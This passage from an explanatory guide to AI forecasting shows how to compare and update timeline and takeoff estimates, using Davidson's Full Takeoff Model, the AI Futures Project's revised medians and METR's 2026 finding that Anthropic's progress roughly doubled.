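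Davidson's personal forecast of takeoff speed is similarly limited. His median for economic tasks is three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. The forecast allows for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months because of catastrophic risks.

This condition matters most to anyone whose decisions could break it. A government deciding whether to slow AI down can use these forecasts to see what might happen if it does nothing, but not to predict what will happen overall, because its own decision affects whether the condition holds.

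Some forecasters publish both a model's timeline and an overall forecast. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes its model's timeline from an overall median of 20 to 30 years for transformative AI. The overall figure allows for regulation, other delays and the possibility that the model is wrong.

### Comparing the same milestones

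Two dates can also differ because they refer to different events. The forecasting site Metaculus's definition of AGI requires robotics abilities, which could make it harder to meet than a definition based on remote work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. But it doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights, so an AI might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If a grid put a Metaculus date next to a date for automating remote work, readers wouldn't know which event to expect first.

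Similar numbers can be just as misleading. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048, while the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047. The first group made its forecasts in 2022 and used the Metaculus definition. The second answered in 2026, under a definition that requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The second group's median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. They gave that an 80% chance, so they saw about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

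Takeoff length depends on which milestones are used to measure it, even within one set of simulations. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses several pairs of milestones, and these are the results from the Full Takeoff Model's main set of random simulations.

| Start and end of takeoff | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AI can automate 20% of economic tasks, then 100% | 2.9 years | 7.6 years |
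| AI can automate 20% of research tasks, then 100% | 4.3 years | 9.6 years |
| AI doubles total mental work, then multiplies it by ten | 2.1 years | 5.3 years |
| World output grows by 5% a year, then 20% | 2.4 years | 6.6 years |

The longest median is about twice the shortest, although the simulated events are identical. Takeoff takes longer when measured by research tasks because they are often easier to automate, so AI reaches the 20% mark sooner. *Takeoff speeds report* starts the growth measure at 5% because growth that fast would signal something highly unusual, and ends it at 20% because people would probably struggle to keep up with change that fast.

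A grid could therefore make takeoff look faster under short timelines just because it uses the growth measure in that row and research tasks in the long-timeline row.

### Checking a published grid

Davidson published a small grid that compares the Full Takeoff Model's dates with those of Bio Anchors, the earlier forecast that the model builds on. Each row has a different training requirement.

| FLOP needed for AGI | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Bio Anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date | Published difference |
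|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

A short checklist turns up several problems.

| Question | Answer for this grid |
|---|---|
| How likely is each row? | The grid has no probabilities. Its Full Takeoff Model dates run only from 2038 to 2050, but in the random simulations a fifth of the dates are before 2033 and a fifth are after 2070. |
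| Is each row one scenario or a set of percentiles? | Each row is a scenario with stated inputs, so its figures belong together. |
| Do the settings fit together? | Yes. Wider gaps go with higher requirements. But both inputs change from row to row, so the grid can't isolate the effect of either. |
| What conditions apply to every cell? | AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods, firms put AI to use without delay, and nobody slows it down deliberately. |
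| Do the columns use the same milestone? | No. The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, while the Full Takeoff Model dates are for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. |
| Do the numbers add up? | Not in the last row, where the dates are 12 years apart and the published difference is 8. |

Davidson says in a note that the two columns use different milestones. Automating all cognitive tasks is harder than reaching transformative AI, so the Full Takeoff Model's dates would be even earlier if both columns used the easier milestone. The published differences in the first two rows therefore understate how far his model shortens timelines. To interpret the last row, readers would need to know which of its three numbers is wrong.

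A wider gap also brings AGI forward if the training requirement stays the same. If the gap in the last row were four orders of magnitude instead of six, full automation would come later than 2050. The six years between the last two rows therefore understate how much a higher training requirement alone would delay AGI.

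## How should a grid change as evidence arrives?

New evidence can change the probabilities of a scenario grid's rows and columns, or the numbers in its cells. Each year that ends without AGI also rules out the outcomes in which it arrived that year.

A forecaster revises each timeline's probability by multiplying it by the chance of seeing the evidence on that timeline, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. As an example with invented chances, suppose researchers find that AI has made AI research much faster.

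| Timeline | Old probability | Chance of the finding | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 40% | 12% | 60% |
| Medium | 50% | 12% | 6% | 30% |
| Long | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% |

As in the earlier example, this shift in probabilities shortens the average takeoff in Davidson's grid by almost a year and a half. The finding should also reduce the grid's takeoff estimate for the short timeline (3.7 years) if AI has sped up research more than the model assumed for that timeline. If the model already assumed that speed-up, reducing the estimate would count the same evidence twice.

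### Removing dates that have passed

In Davidson's 2023 simulations with random inputs, AGI arrives by early 2025 in 1% of runs and by early 2029 in 10%. Interpolating between those dates gives about 5% by the end of 2026. If 2026 ends without AGI, a forecaster should delete those runs and divide the remaining probabilities by 95%. The chance of AGI by early 2029 then falls from 10% to about 5%, because about half of the runs that reach AGI by that date do so before the end of 2026. The median moves only from 2043 to 2044 or 2045.

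The absence of AGI in 2026 is weak evidence because AGI hasn't arrived by then in 95% of the runs. An easier milestone can be more informative. AI reaches the wake-up point of 6% of tasks by the end of 2026 in about 12% of the runs, so a forecaster who thinks AI has already passed that point should discard the other 88%. Removing only the runs in which AGI has already arrived would leave many in which AI is much less capable than the forecaster thinks it is.

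The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, reduce uncertainty about when the Automated Coder milestone will arrive, but could easily increase it. If the milestone starts to look further away, the remaining probability spreads over more years, partly because computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years.

### New inputs for the Full Takeoff Model

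The LessWrong update of Davidson's model, written in early 2025, changed two inputs, one of which was the growth of effective compute. Epoch AI's newer data showed training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. Together these made effective compute grow roughly twelvefold a year, compared with the about 2.5-fold assumed in the original model.

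The other was the training requirement for AGI, which fell from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. The update assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, after training on roughly 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, automating 100% takes another 5.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The 2.5% is a judgement, and the update gives 1% to 10% as the plausible range.

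| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

After allowing for slower growth in some scenarios, the update settled on a date of around 2030.

Of the two changes, only the faster growth clearly shortens the takeoff. The lower requirement brings AGI forward, but the update left the gap from 20% to 100% of tasks at four orders of magnitude. Even without AI's help, crossing that gap takes ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth and less than four at twelvefold. In the original model, the crossing began in 2036 and took about four years. With both changes, it begins in 2026 and takes two to three years. Davidson expected a lower requirement to go with a narrower gap, so a forecaster who followed his reasoning would shorten the takeoff further.

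In the update's aggressive scenario, AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026. The scenario assumed that AI could already do 10% of AI research tasks in 2024 and that growth would not slow. One early sign would be at least tenfold growth in AI companies' revenue during 2025, but in December 2025 the AI Futures Project put that growth at about 4.1-fold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers were still in control of AI development at Anthropic in November 2026, so the aggressive date is almost certainly wrong.

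But the central scenario may have put AI's effect on the pace of research too late. It had AI doing a fifth of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 but barely changing the overall pace of progress until 2028. METR now estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. A forecaster should therefore remove the aggressive outcome without automatically making the other dates later.

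### How the AI Futures Project's medians moved

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) to mean that its authors expected AGI in 2027. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later because AGI could arrive many decades after 2027 but only a few years before it.

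In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its model's median for full coding automation three to five years later. The new model's date for the superhuman coder was about five years later than that of the most comparable version of the old model, when both used Lifland's central inputs.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
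| New estimates of inputs, mostly about task horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Chips for experiments included as a limit on research | 1 year |

The old model left out diminishing returns. In it, if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would keep growing twice as fast forever, even as new ideas became harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated the help from early AI. The later date mostly reflects changes to the model rather than disappointing AI progress, since the project attributes only 0.6 years of the delay to AI's task horizons growing more slowly than it had predicted.

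Kokotajlo also listed the evidence that would change his timelines. He would shorten them if task horizons kept growing at their current pace or faster, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled. He was eager for reliable data on how much AI speeds up coding. He thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies had recently gained a lot from scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could not keep scaling it so quickly.

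The slowdown did not come. In January, METR (2026) released new horizon estimates based on more tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's old estimate, though it too predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In April, the AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update, which added methods based on revenue and coding speed, shortened their timelines only slightly but increased their confidence somewhat.

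The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speedup. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone has made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that it puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

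All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's earlier median was around 2030, as thezvi reports. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both milestones fall in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

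| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speed-up of staff, as they report it, keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| AI's contribution keeps rising faster with each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

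The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because several rely on data from the same company. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR has misread its data, they could all be wrong together.

The February date comes from the full AI Futures Model. In its median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The date is later if the simulations must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, because that growth is slower than in most simulations that match only the November figure.

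Filtering also puts a lot of trust in a model that did not expect this result. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of simulations had a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% confident in the model, and the best alternative gave this result a 40% chance. After the finding, confidence in the model should drop to

(0.9 × 4%) ÷ (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40%) ≈ 47%

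The surviving simulations show what the model implies about fast progress, but the result is also evidence that the model needs changing. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not reach strong conclusions.

A forecaster who expects to revise a probability upwards should usually do so at once. In December 2025 Kokotajlo mentioned private information that he expected to shorten his timelines within a few months. Suppose his chance of AGI by 2030 had been 30%, with an even chance that the news would raise it to 40%. He would then have to lower it to 20% if the news didn't come, or the 30% was already too low. On thezvi, Mowshowitz similarly argues that forecasters should have made many of the updates they made after METR's report months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

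### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

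With models from all developers included, the figure is only 1.4. METR suggests the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If AI caused 80% of this smaller acceleration too, it would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.3. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. The public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

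Progress can speed up without AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data and compared how well they predicted results held back from the fit. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, a new kind of AI that works through a problem before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% figure is a guess.

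Staff reports are even less certain. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic warned in June that its engineers' eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated their real gain in productivity. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the pace of progress might only double, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

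Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is helping, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

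Small differences in wording have mattered too. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

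Ramez Naam, the main dissenter, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real research, where the work is messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

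Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published comparable figures. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks at Anthropic, so both could be right. Benchmark scores could be rising twice as fast while AI's ability to do real research improves much more slowly. In that case, AI would reach benchmark milestones early but replace human researchers late, and a grid that measured takeoff from the first to the second should show a longer takeoff.

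There is fairly strong evidence that progress on well-specified tasks has accelerated at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about how much of that acceleration AI caused and whether real research has accelerated as much elsewhere. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to short timelines, but not treat 1.7 as a precise measurement. More comparable data may come, because OpenAI has published the trend in how well its models predict text during the first stage of training and asked other companies to do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

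### Which evidence changes the timeline, and which the takeoff?

Some evidence changes mainly the arrival date, and some also changes what should follow it.

| Evidence | Timeline | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Longer task horizons | Earlier | Little direct effect |
| Research that is faster because of AI | Earlier | Faster, if the gains continue after AI automates coding |
| Higher AI revenue | Earlier | Faster, if companies can buy more chips with it |
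| A temporary pause in training | Later | No change, unless the pause falls within the takeoff |

Task horizons help show how close AI is to replacing programmers, but not how quickly it will improve afterwards. An accelerating rise in horizons would be a warning of a fast takeoff, but METR may not be able to measure one. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, can complete 40-hour tasks half the time, but the longest task in METR's benchmark takes 30 hours. In December 2025, Kokotajlo feared that METR would have to give up measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much to build and test.

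A measured research speed-up is relevant to both questions because it shows how much AI already contributes to its own improvement. For takeoff, its growth matters more than its level. A speed-up that has stayed at 1.7 for a year suggests a limit, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, while one that climbed from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Most of today's speed-up could come from coding. If so, it would be weak evidence of how quickly research taste will improve, which is the main influence on takeoff in the AI Futures Model.

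Revenue is easier to observe but hard to translate into a date. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project started from AI revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Todd put growth at an annualised eightfold in early 2026, which would move the date to early 2030. Neither rate is likely to last that long, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. Kokotajlo therefore trusts this method less than the model.

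A deliberate pause delays AGI without making it harder to build. During METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if there is no such slowdown, so a pause that pushed the date into 2028 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

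If AI companies stop training for six months before takeoff begins and then resume at their old pace, every later milestone moves back six months and the takeoff stays the same length. If they stop during takeoff, the takeoff lasts six months longer. If chip production continues during either pause, progress may be faster when training resumes, which would recover some of the lost time.

A pause in training also changes which simulations to remove once their dates have passed. If training stops for six months in 2027 and the year ends without a superhuman AI researcher, a forecaster should delete only the simulations that predicted one in the first half of the year. Those that predicted one in the second half could still be right about the technology, so their dates should move six months later.
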